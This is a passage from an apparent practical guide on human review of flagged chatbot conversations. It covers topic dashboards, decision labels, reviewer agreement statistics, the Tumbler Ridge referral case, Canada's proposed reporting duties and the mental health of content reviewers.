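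But fixed groups go out of date. In its simplest mode, Taxi assigns each new item to the nearest existing group, even if the fit is poor, so it would file a new kind of problem under an old topic. Dar acknowledges that old groups can distort the view of new data. One of Taxi's experimental modes has a "none of these" option, and a chat operator could chart how many conversations are assigned to it. A sensible arrangement would be to keep fixed groups for the trend charts and make a fresh set each month to look for new topics.

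Even fresh groups can miss problems. In *LOGOS* (2025), groups built by a language model covered most of a list of known failures in AI systems, but none matched conversation resets or withheld information. A team should check that the groups include the problems it already knows about.

### A small dashboard for a maths chatbot

A school or clinic can start with a much simpler dashboard. *Monitoring student safety during generative chats* describes a 2024 dashboard for Rori, a chatbot that teaches maths. Rori's developer built the dashboard in Streamlit, a tool for making simple web pages from Python code. Rori screens students' messages with a list of banned words and OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores each message in categories such as self-harm and violence.

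The dashboard shows the banned words that students used and how many messages exceeded the current threshold in a given period. For each category, it shows a histogram of all scores and a list of the highest-scoring messages. Staff check every message above the threshold to see whether a student needs help in the real world.

The most useful feature may be a display of the six messages closest to the threshold, three just above it and three just below. Someone can read them in under a minute and get a rough sense of whether the threshold is in the right place. Six messages are too few to measure precision, though. If all three above the threshold are harmless, the true share of real problems there could still be as high as 63%, so the six are best treated as a reason to read 50 more.

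OpenAI changes the classifier from time to time and expects customers to recalibrate their thresholds. The histograms help with this because a sudden shift in the whole distribution of scores suggests a new model rather than a change in every student at once. The design is based on one team's experience, and there is no published test of whether it helped staff catch more cases. It would take little work to add a p-chart, which tracks a proportion over time, and mark classifier version changes on it. At a single school, staff without access to transcripts shouldn't see very small counts, since "Year 9, self-harm: 1" could identify a pupil.

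### Single cases that a group can hide

The most serious objection to topic dashboards is that they can miss the worst conversation, which may be the only one of its kind. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Averaging ratings across a group makes such a conversation even harder to find. If a group of 400 conversations contains 399 rated 1 for concern and one rated 5, its average is 1.01, and the group looks as harmless as its neighbours on a coloured map.

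Privacy rules can remove rare cases. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep. A new danger that came up three times a day would take 17 days to reach that size. Anthropic turns off the minimum size when it uses Clio for safety work, and shows the results only to a few authorised staff. Other operators should also give reviewers a version without the minimum, and everyone else a version with it.

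The dashboard should also show each group's highest score next to its average and list the conversations that fit their group worst. Individual flags must still go to the queue, however harmless their group looks.

None of these precautions would help much with the man who asked when it gets dark on Tuesday, because each of his conversations would look typical of its topic. To catch him, the software would have to combine each user's conversations before grouping them, which means building a profile of every user. An operator could reasonably limit the profiles to users with at least one moderately high score, but might then miss him.

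## Consistent decisions and escalation

Suppose the software does combine the messages of the man who asked when it gets dark on Tuesday, and two reviewers each read his whole week. One escalates the case. The other dismisses it because the man never mentioned violence. Although both read carefully, his former manager's safety would depend on which of them was on shift. Cases like this will always need judgement, but an operator can make sure that reviewers answer the same questions and decide in advance who is told about the hard cases.

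### The decision form

Reviewers need few enough labels to remember them all, and each label should lead to a different next step. This set might suit the example service, though the deadlines are guesses.

| Label | When to use it | Who acts next | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | The text is harmless, or the detection is correct but needs no response | Nobody | None |
| Chatbot fault | A reply was wrong, dangerous or against the operator's rules | Product lead | One working day |
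| Rule broken | The user broke a rule and nobody seems to be in danger | The reviewer, who can restrict the account | One day |
| Possible danger | Someone may be seriously hurt, even if the reviewer has doubts | Second reader, then the duty lead | One hour |
| Can't tell | The text fits more than one label | Second reader | End of the shift |

A conversation can have two labels. If a chatbot has told a patient to take too much of a medicine, the conversation is labelled both a chatbot fault and a possible danger, and the shorter of the two deadlines applies.

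The written criteria for each label should consist largely of borderline examples, because a phrase like "credible threat" means little to a new reviewer without them. For possible danger, reviewers should judge separately how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. Two reviewers who disagree about whether the man is "high risk" may agree that he could kill someone and disagree only about how likely that is.

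The reason field needs one sentence naming the message and the criterion that decided the case. Unlike "Seems fine", a reason such as "Dialogue for chapter nine, with drafts going back three weeks" gives a colleague details they can check in seconds and disprove if they are wrong.

How much a second reader helps depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. Suppose each reader misses 30% of real problems and escalates 5% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are independent.

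| Rule | Real problems missed | Harmless cases escalated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader decides | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two readers can escalate | 9% | 10% |
| Both readers must agree to escalate | 51% | 0.25% |

Real readers tend to find the same cases hard, so the true gains will be smaller. Letting either reader escalate makes sense inside the organisation, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time. Requiring both readers to agree makes more sense before an irreversible step such as a call to the police, provided the duty lead can act alone in an emergency.

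Letting either reader escalate reduces misses only if the second reader also sees cases that the first dismissed, and few teams have time for that outside the most dangerous categories. Second readings of only the cases already marked as possible danger take less time. If there are 12 a day, they take 48 of the 72 minutes the example team has to spare, leaving time to sample only six unflagged conversations. The second reader should answer before seeing the first reader's decision, for the same reason that reviewers should answer before seeing a model's decision.

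The rota should name a duty lead and a deputy for every shift, because a message to "the safety team" can leave each member assuming someone else has dealt with it. If neither person responds by the deadline, the case should go to the next person up. A lead who overrules a reader should record why.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's main account of the case is a letter of 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the future attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

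The letter doesn't mention any disagreement. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. A spokeswoman said the threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events.

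On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had not detected.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months before the letter, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She wrote that the new criteria don't require a stated target, means or time, and that OpenAI would refer the June account under them if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its detectors' thresholds. Its chief executive,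 Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

OpenAI's public wording also became firmer. In August 2025, between the ban and the attack, the company said it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Its April 2026 post omits the word "may".

OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the account is plausible, but the company made that claim after it knew what had happened. A fairer test would remove identifying details from the June conversations, mix them with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who don't know the case.

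### What detection, review and the referral rule each did

| Stage | First account, June 2025 | Second account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The system flagged it | OpenAI has not said whether the system flagged it |
| Review | Reviewers read it, and staff disagreed about the danger | OpenAI says it did not know of the account before the attack |
| Escalation | Leaders considered a referral and decided against it | OpenAI gave the account to the police after the attack |

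The referral rule kept the first account's case from going further. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference, and review largely worked, since people read the conversations, some were alarmed, and the question reached the company's leaders.

That rule required the danger to be imminent, and the attack came eight months later, so the leaders may have applied the rule correctly in the ordinary sense of "imminent". But the rule was poorly suited to threats that are credible but distant. Banning the user was also a poor substitute for a referral, because it closed the account OpenAI was watching and left her free to open another. An operator could instead have an outside expert assess such a case, set a date to review it again, and watch for the user's return.

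OpenAI says its current criteria cover the June account, although they still use the word "imminent". The word must therefore now include either threats that are months away or threats that seem closer than they turn out to be, and reviewers can learn which meaning applies only from examples.

The second account is more likely to involve a failure of detection. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed a Mother Jones journalist who had reviewed much of the chat history. The journalist had asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what anyone did about it, but the company declined to answer.

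Who made the June decision is also in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that team was involved and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. No court has ruled on this. A dated record of who recommended what and who made the decision would be the obvious way to settle it.

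It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a referral. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, The Wall Street Journal reported. The conversations might have been the missing piece for officers who already had reason to worry, or they might have led to one more visit. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI is more confident. According to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, it asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". (The RCMP is Canada's federal police force.)

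### How readily to call the police

People who want a lower threshold for referrals argue that a company can see threats nobody else can, and that a missed attack can't be undone. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He objects that only people who profit from the product examine the safety systems.

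The objection to a lower threshold is that most of the extra reports will be about people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose in one year reviewers at a large service find 1,000 users whose talk of violence worries them, and five of these users later attack someone.

| Referral rule | Users referred | Future attackers among them | False reports | Attackers not referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
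| Strict | 20 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Lower | 300 | 4 | 296 | 1 |

The lower rule alerts the police to two more attackers but also produces 278 more false reports, or 139 per additional attacker. If the police stop only half of the attackers they hear about, there are 278 more false reports for each additional attack prevented.

Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what a report leads to. Many people would accept 278 short conversations with a police officer to prevent a school shooting, but fewer would accept 278 armed searches, some of them in the homes of people in a mental health crisis. The operator doesn't control how the police respond, but it can state its uncertainty in the report and include the messages that make the threat less credible.

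OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families. Al-Sibai described an angry public reaction in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may report some to the police. A lower threshold could even reduce the number of attackers reviewers see if it leads people with violent thoughts to stop mentioning them to a chatbot, though nobody has measured this.

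Most of the real figures for the table are unknown, since OpenAI has said how many referrals it made in one quarter but not how many proved justified. Until operators publish outcomes, neither side can show that its preferred threshold is right. A low threshold for internal expert assessment is easier to defend, because it takes staff time and reduces privacy somewhat but doesn't send an officer to anyone's home.

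### Reporting duties since the attack

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), an online safety bill, in June 2026. It covers chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human.

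The bill's chatbot sections require each operator to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide when to notify the police, and how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. They don't require operators to call the police, and an operator with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The operator would have to publish most of its report but leave out the circumstances of each notification. Even so, counts from several companies would improve on what is public now.

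The regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. An Epoch Times opinion article on how the bill treats chatbots argues that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to do more than the law requires. British Columbia's attorney general, by contrast, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, as reported in The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement that lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

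A court may impose a duty to protect on chatbot operators before Parliament does. British Columbia's claim against OpenAI, filed in California in September, relies on the 1976 ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That ruling obliges therapists to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, and unlike a therapist, a chatbot operator has millions of users and no professional relationship with any of them.

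The official inquiry that might establish what reviewers saw is also unfinished. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. By the end of October the company had asked a court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), another Canadian Press report.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

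A dozen people disagreeing about one account is a sign that the criteria are unclear, but most disagreements never come to light because only one person reads each case. To find them, an operator can give the same cases to two reviewers. Suppose they read 200 flagged conversations separately, with these results:

| | B: problem | B: no problem | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: problem | 4 | 4 | 8 |
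| A: no problem | 4 | 188 | 192 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

They agree on 192 of the 200 cases, or 96%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked eight cases at random would also agree on most of them, simply because both would clear nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Each reviewer marks 4% of cases as problems, so the agreement to expect by chance is

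$$p_e = 0.04 \times 0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.96 = 0.9232.$$

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.9232}{1 - 0.9232} \approx 0.48$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these reviewers are about halfway between the two. At least one of them saw a problem in 12 conversations, and they agreed on only four of those.

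Kappa depends on how common real problems are, so an operator shouldn't compare it between a queue where they are common and one where they are rare. If half the cases were problems and the reviewers still agreed on 96%, kappa would be 0.92. The estimate from the 200 cases is also rough because they include so few problems, and its plausible range runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Kappa also doesn't show why people disagree. If reviewer A had marked all eight disputed cases and B none of them, kappa would still be 0.48. That would mean A has a lower threshold than B, which discussing the criteria might fix. An even split suggests that the two reviewers notice different things. The operator should always publish the table along with the kappa, and someone should read the eight disputed conversations.

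High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. Two reviewers trained to treat every mention of fiction as harmless will agree with each other, and both be wrong, when a user lies about writing a story. A review team can detect such shared errors only by testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

### Blind re-review and calibration meetings

In blind re-review, a reviewer judges a case without knowing that it already has a decision. Giving the case to a different reviewer tests whether two people apply the criteria alike, and returning it to the original reviewer several weeks later tests whether one person applies them consistently. The system should mix these cases into the normal queue, because people read more carefully when they know they are checking a colleague's work.

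Microsoft's *Reviewer training* says the company periodically checks decisions to make sure reviewers apply its policies consistently, but it gives no agreement figures.

A small team has to choose its re-reviews carefully. If the example team rereads five randomly chosen dismissals a day, it spends 20 minutes a day and covers 150 cases a month. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the seven real problems in the daily queue. About 1% of dismissals are then wrong, so the team would reread one or two of them a month, and the second reader might catch one. Random rereading therefore finds few missed problems, although it does measure consistency. The team would find more by choosing more dismissals with high detector scores or from categories where reviewers often disagree. When a re-review shows that a dismissal was wrong, the team should reopen the case at once instead of waiting for the monthly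 figures.

Calibration meetings deal with disagreements found in re-review. Before the meeting, every reviewer judges the same ten or so cases alone and submits an answer with a reason. The chair then shows all the answers together, and the group discusses only the cases where answers differed. Each discussion should end with a ruling and a new example in the written criteria. The group can check whether agreement has improved by judging new cases a few weeks later, since reusing the old ones would mostly test memory.

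Reviewers who meet to discuss cases may learn to agree with the most senior person there. Collecting their answers before the meeting helps, as does inviting a clinician or threat-assessment expert who doesn't manage them. An hour's meeting for all three reviewers uses time in which they could read 45 cases, a fifth of the example team's day, so the team probably can't meet more than once a month.

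### Appeals and outcomes

Appeals reveal some of the decisions that were too harsh. Suppose an operator bans 40 users in a month, ten appeal, and it reinstates three. Reviewers were wrong in 30% of the appealed cases and in at least 7.5% of all bans. The real share could be higher, because some wrongly banned users will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. Blind re-review of bans that nobody appealed would help find the errors that appeals miss. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is unfortunate wording. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and have the authority to reverse the decision.

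Nobody appeals against a dismissal, so the operator can't use appeals to find dangers that reviewers missed. It has to ask the police, the school or the family what happened after a referral, and check later reports of harm against its old cases. Many of these requests will go unanswered, and the operator should then record the outcome as "unknown", since a missing reply doesn't mean the report was a false alarm.

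Even when an operator learns the outcome of a case, it should interpret that outcome carefully. A reviewer can make a reasonable decision based on the available messages and a disaster can still follow. Missed attacks also make the news, while an unnecessary police visit that frightens a novelist usually doesn't. An operator that revises its criteria only after disasters will gradually report more and more people. Whoever revises the criteria should consider unnecessary referrals alongside missed attacks.

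The operator should date every version of its criteria and record which version applied to each decision. When it lowers its threshold for referral, it should also reread serious cases that it closed under the old one. A service that banned 300 users for violent talk in the past year could reread those cases in 20 hours, at four minutes per case. OpenAI was already revising its criteria in the months before the attack, so it may have had a rule that covered the June account in time to act on it. O'Leary's letter does not mention any review of previously closed cases.

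## How disturbing content affects reviewers

Second readings and re-reviews make decisions more consistent, but they also expose more people to the worst conversations. On the example service, reviewers mark about 12 cases a day as possible danger, and two people read each one. With three reviewers, each person reads eight serious cases a day, or 1,800 in a working year of 225 days. The Pulitzer Center's investigation of the team that reads flagged ChatGPT conversations opens with the account of Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

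Nobody seems to have measured how disturbing content affects people who review chatbot conversations. The closest evidence is about content moderators, crisis line workers, and people who label text for AI systems or test those systems.

### Trauma symptoms, burnout and distress

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering, such as intrusive images, nightmares or feeling constantly on edge. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness about the work, and an endless queue can cause it even when none of the content is disturbing. If 300 false alarms a week have worn a reviewer out, a better detector would probably help more than trauma counselling. Psychological distress is a broader term that includes anxiety, low mood and trouble functioning from any cause.

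Researchers mostly measure these with questionnaires.

| Harm | Questionnaire | Range | How researchers read the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological distress | CORE-10, ten questions about the past week | 0–40 | Up to 10 is healthy, 13 or more suggests depression, 25 or more is severe |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Ten questions in the ProQOL, about the past 30 days | 10–50 | Up to 22 is low, above 41 is high |
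| Burnout | Ten other questions in the ProQOL | 10–50 | The same |
| Secondary and vicarious trauma | SVTS, 17 statements such as "I often feel sad" | 17–85 | Higher is worse |

Questionnaires can overstate how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 19 American moderators a PTSD questionnaire, and five scored above the cutoff. When trained clinical interviewers assessed the same 19 people, only one had PTSD. The interviews did find more trauma symptoms among the moderators than among 26 people in similar jobs (data labellers and technical support staff), with average scores of 4.9 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 80.

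Estimates also depend on which harm a study measures. The review *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* includes one study in which 6% of volunteers had moderate or high emotional exhaustion and another in which 77% had symptoms of compassion fatigue, the strain of caring about people in trouble.

### A survey of 160 moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. The response rate of about 80% is a strength of the study, because in an open online survey nobody knows how many people chose not to answer.

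About 24% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and 34% scored 13 or more, the level associated with depression. Their average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general population sample that Spence and DeMarco cite.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly (95% interval 0.6 to 8.4), and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. For trauma symptoms, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points. The weekly or monthly group therefore scored nearly the same as the group that saw such content less often. If exposure causes the difference, giving reviewers some days without disturbing cases could help considerably.

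The survey also covered the company's wellbeing services, which about two-thirds of moderators used. Moderators who used them had fewer trauma symptoms than those who didn't, but their distress was not significantly different. The trauma result only just reached statistical significance and the distress result narrowly missed it, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from the contrast. About 61% of all moderators said the services made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought their mental health had improved.

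Nearly a third had at least some doubt about whether the services were confidential. These people had more distress, more trauma symptoms and lower wellbeing.

### Why one survey cannot show cause

Spence and DeMarco asked everyone these questions only once, so their survey can't show whether exposure or distress came first. Exposure may cause distress, but distress may also raise reported exposure, because the question was about content that the moderators found distressing. Someone who is already struggling may be upset by a post that a colleague quickly forgets. A third factor could also affect both, such as a manager who hands out the worst material and gives little support.

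The same problem can hide the benefit of a useful service. Suppose counselling lowers a person's distress score by five points, but only people who start at 18 use it, while their colleagues score 13 throughout. A survey taken after counselling would find no difference between the two groups. Doubts about confidentiality are equally hard to interpret, since they may stop people from speaking openly to a counsellor, or people in distress may trust their employer less.

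A survey of current moderators leaves out those who have already left. If the most affected moderators resign, the survey will understate the harm the job does.

Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that daily hours spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression symptoms among 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America. Poor workplace culture did predict depression. But their analysis adjusted for distress from intrusive memories of the work, which exposure may cause, so the adjustment could have hidden part of exposure's effect.

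The two studies' samples also differed in exposure. Over 40% of Spence and DeMarco's sample saw distressing content less than once a month or never, while Gauthier and colleagues' moderators averaged three hours of it a day. Going from rare to daily exposure may matter more than going from two hours a day to four. Neither study establishes a safe number of hours, although Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily limits.

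### Following moderators for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids part of this problem. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who were offered a resilience programme. In paid sessions during their shifts, they practised skills such as calming the nervous system and changing how they talked to themselves. Attendance was 80% to 90%.

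All 311 participants completed surveys in their first three months on the job and again after five to ten months. Only 131 also did so after 11 to 16 months, and the table gives their average scores.

| Measure | First three months | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping people (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
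| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Every measure got slightly worse between the first and last surveys. The changes in burnout, satisfaction and resilience were small but statistically significant, while the change in trauma symptoms was not significant. Its plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.7, so a modest increase is possible.

Savio and colleagues had no control group, so they can't tell whether the programme kept trauma scores steady or the scores would have stayed steady anyway. They argue that denying moderators support for the sake of an experiment would be unethical. That is a fair objection to giving one group no support at all, but the company could have compared two programmes, as Savio and colleagues suggest for future research, or started the programme at different times in different teams.

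The drop from 311 people to 131 is worrying because the 180 people without a third survey were already doing worse at the second. The published averages imply that their average burnout score was 19.4 at that point, compared with 17.7 for the 131 who went on. Some of the 180 had joined too late to reach the third survey, and others had left or stopped answering, but the company's data don't show how many were in each group.

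The first survey also came about two months into the job on average, so the baseline already includes any harm from the first weeks. And TaskUs screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them.

All six authors work for TaskUs, which designed the programme and has a commercial interest in showing that its moderators are safe. The research team promised confidentiality and was separate from the staff who ran the sessions, but some employees may still have been reluctant to tell their employer's researchers that the work was hurting them. The study is reasonable evidence that people who pass the screening, get paid time for support and stay for a year don't deteriorate much on average, but it is weak evidence that the programme itself helps.

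A reviewer can also become seriously ill even when the average effect is mild. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years of moderating images of sexual assault and child abuse. She had daily panic attacks for a year and intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and medication helped only partly.

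### Reading about harm instead of seeing it

Most moderators in these studies saw a mixture of images, video and text. The best-known evidence that text alone can also be harmful comes from workers in Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, describes about three dozen employees of the outsourcing company Sama. From November 2021, they labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, which OpenAI used to build a detector for toxic text.

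One worker had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of a sexual act in front of a child. He told Perrigo that by Friday "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture". He had formed the picture himself from the text. This fits with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that moderators who more often think in mental images had more PTSD symptoms.

The workers and the company disagree about the conditions:

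| | Workers' account | Sama's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and two had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. It also said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

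All four employees Perrigo interviewed described being mentally scarred, but four interviews can't show how common this was. Their work also differed from chat review, because the passages they read were chosen as likely to be toxic. Each reviewer on the example service reads 69 flags a day, of which only two or three are real problems. The case does show that text alone can cause serious distress, and that a right to counselling is of little use to people who have no time for it.

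Reading harmful text isn't always distressing. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an exercise in which people tried to provoke chatbots into harmful answers and reviewers then judged the results. Participants generally enjoyed it, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun". But the harmful requests were part of a test. A reviewer of real chats reads what someone has written about their own life, perhaps hours later, and may have no way to contact the writer.

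People who staff crisis lines know more about how disturbing conversations affect those who handle them. For *Holding the Line*, Sercombe, Devine and colleagues (2024) surveyed 422 of these workers in Australia, 93 of whom worked mainly by chat. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, the chat workers scored 1.9 points higher for distress than the telephone workers on a scale from 10 to 50 (95% interval 0.1 to 3.7). Possible reasons are that chat lines attract more suicidal people and, as Sercombe and colleagues suggest, that chat workers less often learn how a case ended. About 40% of all workers said that conversations ending in uncertainty had affected their wellbeing, and 44% said the same of clients who expected more than the workers could give.

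Chat reviewers usually don't find out what happened to the people in danger. They avoid the arguments and sexual calls that also trouble crisis workers, but they miss much of the satisfaction of helping people, which about 80% of the crisis workers felt at a moderate or high level. A reviewer who dismisses a thousand flags a month and never hears the outcomes has less chance of feeling it. Operators should tell reviewers about any good outcomes they learn of, such as a user accepting help after an alert.

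Some research on crisis lines is encouraging. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, all participants had low burnout and secondary traumatic stress. Their anxiety, stress and trauma symptoms were worse in the week before a shift than in the week after it. Perhaps they dreaded the shift. If so, a day off from serious cases may not give reviewers much rest, because they may spend it worrying about the next day.

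### Rotation in a team of two to five

Large moderation companies can move people between dozens of teams, but a school or a small company may have only two reviewers. If two people are on duty for serious cases each day and both read all 12, each spends 48 minutes on them, while the rest of the team reads routine flags.

| Reviewers | Days a week on serious cases | Serious cases each reads a week | Days a week if one reviewer is away |
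| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 60 | No second reader |
| 3 | 3.3 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | 2.5 |

Rotation doesn't reduce the number of serious cases each reviewer reads. In a team of three, each person still reads 40 a week, but over fewer days. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that this might help, but nobody has tested it on chat review. Rotation also won't completely separate serious cases from routine ones, because the detector will send some serious cases to the routine queue.

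A team of two can't rotate if both must read every serious case. It needs a third person with suitable training, such as a clinician or an experienced colleague from customer support, to take over for a day or two each week. Otherwise, one resignation can lead to another, because the people who stay usually get more work. In *Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders*, managers of Canadian crisis lines said they were short-staffed during the pandemic because stressed responders had quit or taken leave.

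The rota should be in writing. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who test generative AI for harmful output, one participant said that managers gradually moved all the pornographic material to women. Without a written rota, a team of three could similarly come to give the most disturbing conversations to whoever complains least.

### Limits, support and the right to pass on a case

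No study gives a safe limit, so an operator has to choose one and adjust it. Counting serious cases is probably more useful than counting hours, because reviewers spend most of their day on harmless flags. The example team usually sees 12 serious cases a day, so its limit could be 15, though this is a guess. When a reviewer reaches the limit, a named deputy takes the next case, and the deadline for cases involving danger to life still applies. Changes to the screen can reduce exposure further.

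Limits work only if reviewers don't lose money or status by keeping to them. Anthropic paid its participants for their time instead of setting quotas, citing an earlier publication's warning that strict quotas and worries about job performance can add to the stress of viewing harmful content. At Sama, workers got about $70 a month extra for handling explicit material. When the company ended the project, most moved to lower-paid work without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. An operator could avoid this problem by paying reviewers the same whether or not they review serious cases that week.

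Every reviewer should also be able to decline a case without giving a reason. Over 70% of Sercombe and colleagues' crisis workers had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts, either their own or those of someone close to them, and these workers were more distressed. A reviewer whose brother died by suicide may handle most cases well and still be unable to read one about a brother. If reviewers decline a tenth of the 24 serious readings a day, colleagues take on two or three extra, or about ten minutes' work. The operator shouldn't count declined cases against anyone in an appraisal.

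*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests similar protections for people who test AI systems, including warnings, opt-outs and a choice of topics. It also suggests monitoring people's mood, which is difficult in a very small team. If the average distress score of three reviewers jumps, everyone can probably guess whose score rose, and an average of three people is too noisy to be very informative. It would be better for each reviewer to fill in a questionnaire privately with a counsellor, who can compare it with that person's earlier scores.

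The counsellor should come from outside the organisation and send no reports on individuals. Even an invoice can reveal who attended if it lists four sessions in a month for a team of two, so a flat fee is safer. An hour of individual counselling a week for each of the three reviewers would take as long as reviewing 45 cases, or 4% of the team's weekly capacity. The operator should schedule the counselling during working hours, because reviewers with a backlog will otherwise skip it. A reviewer who has nightmares or starts avoiding people should be able to move to other work on the same pay, long before they have had panic attacks for a year.

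Ordinary conversation may help too. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of PTSD and depression, and in Sercombe and colleagues' survey, people who worked from home more had more compassion fatigue. The cause and effect could be reversed in either case, since people who feel bad may withdraw. Chat reviewers sign confidentiality agreements, and cautious reviewers might conclude that they can't mention the job even at home. The agreement should state plainly that reviewers may tell friends and family what kind of work they do and how it affects them, and that they may discuss the details of a case with their counsellor after removing anything that identifies the user.

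## Reducing reviewers' exposure through the interface

Rotas and daily limits control how many serious cases a reviewer opens. An operator can also reduce how much disturbing material the reviewer sees in each one. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an objectionable image a person needs to see to identify it correctly. They proposed several ways of blurring images but had not yet tested them. Most experiments since then have used pictures or video. Their results apply directly to chat logs that contain uploaded photographs or generated images, but most of what a chat reviewer sees is text.

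### Greyscale, blur and cartoon effects

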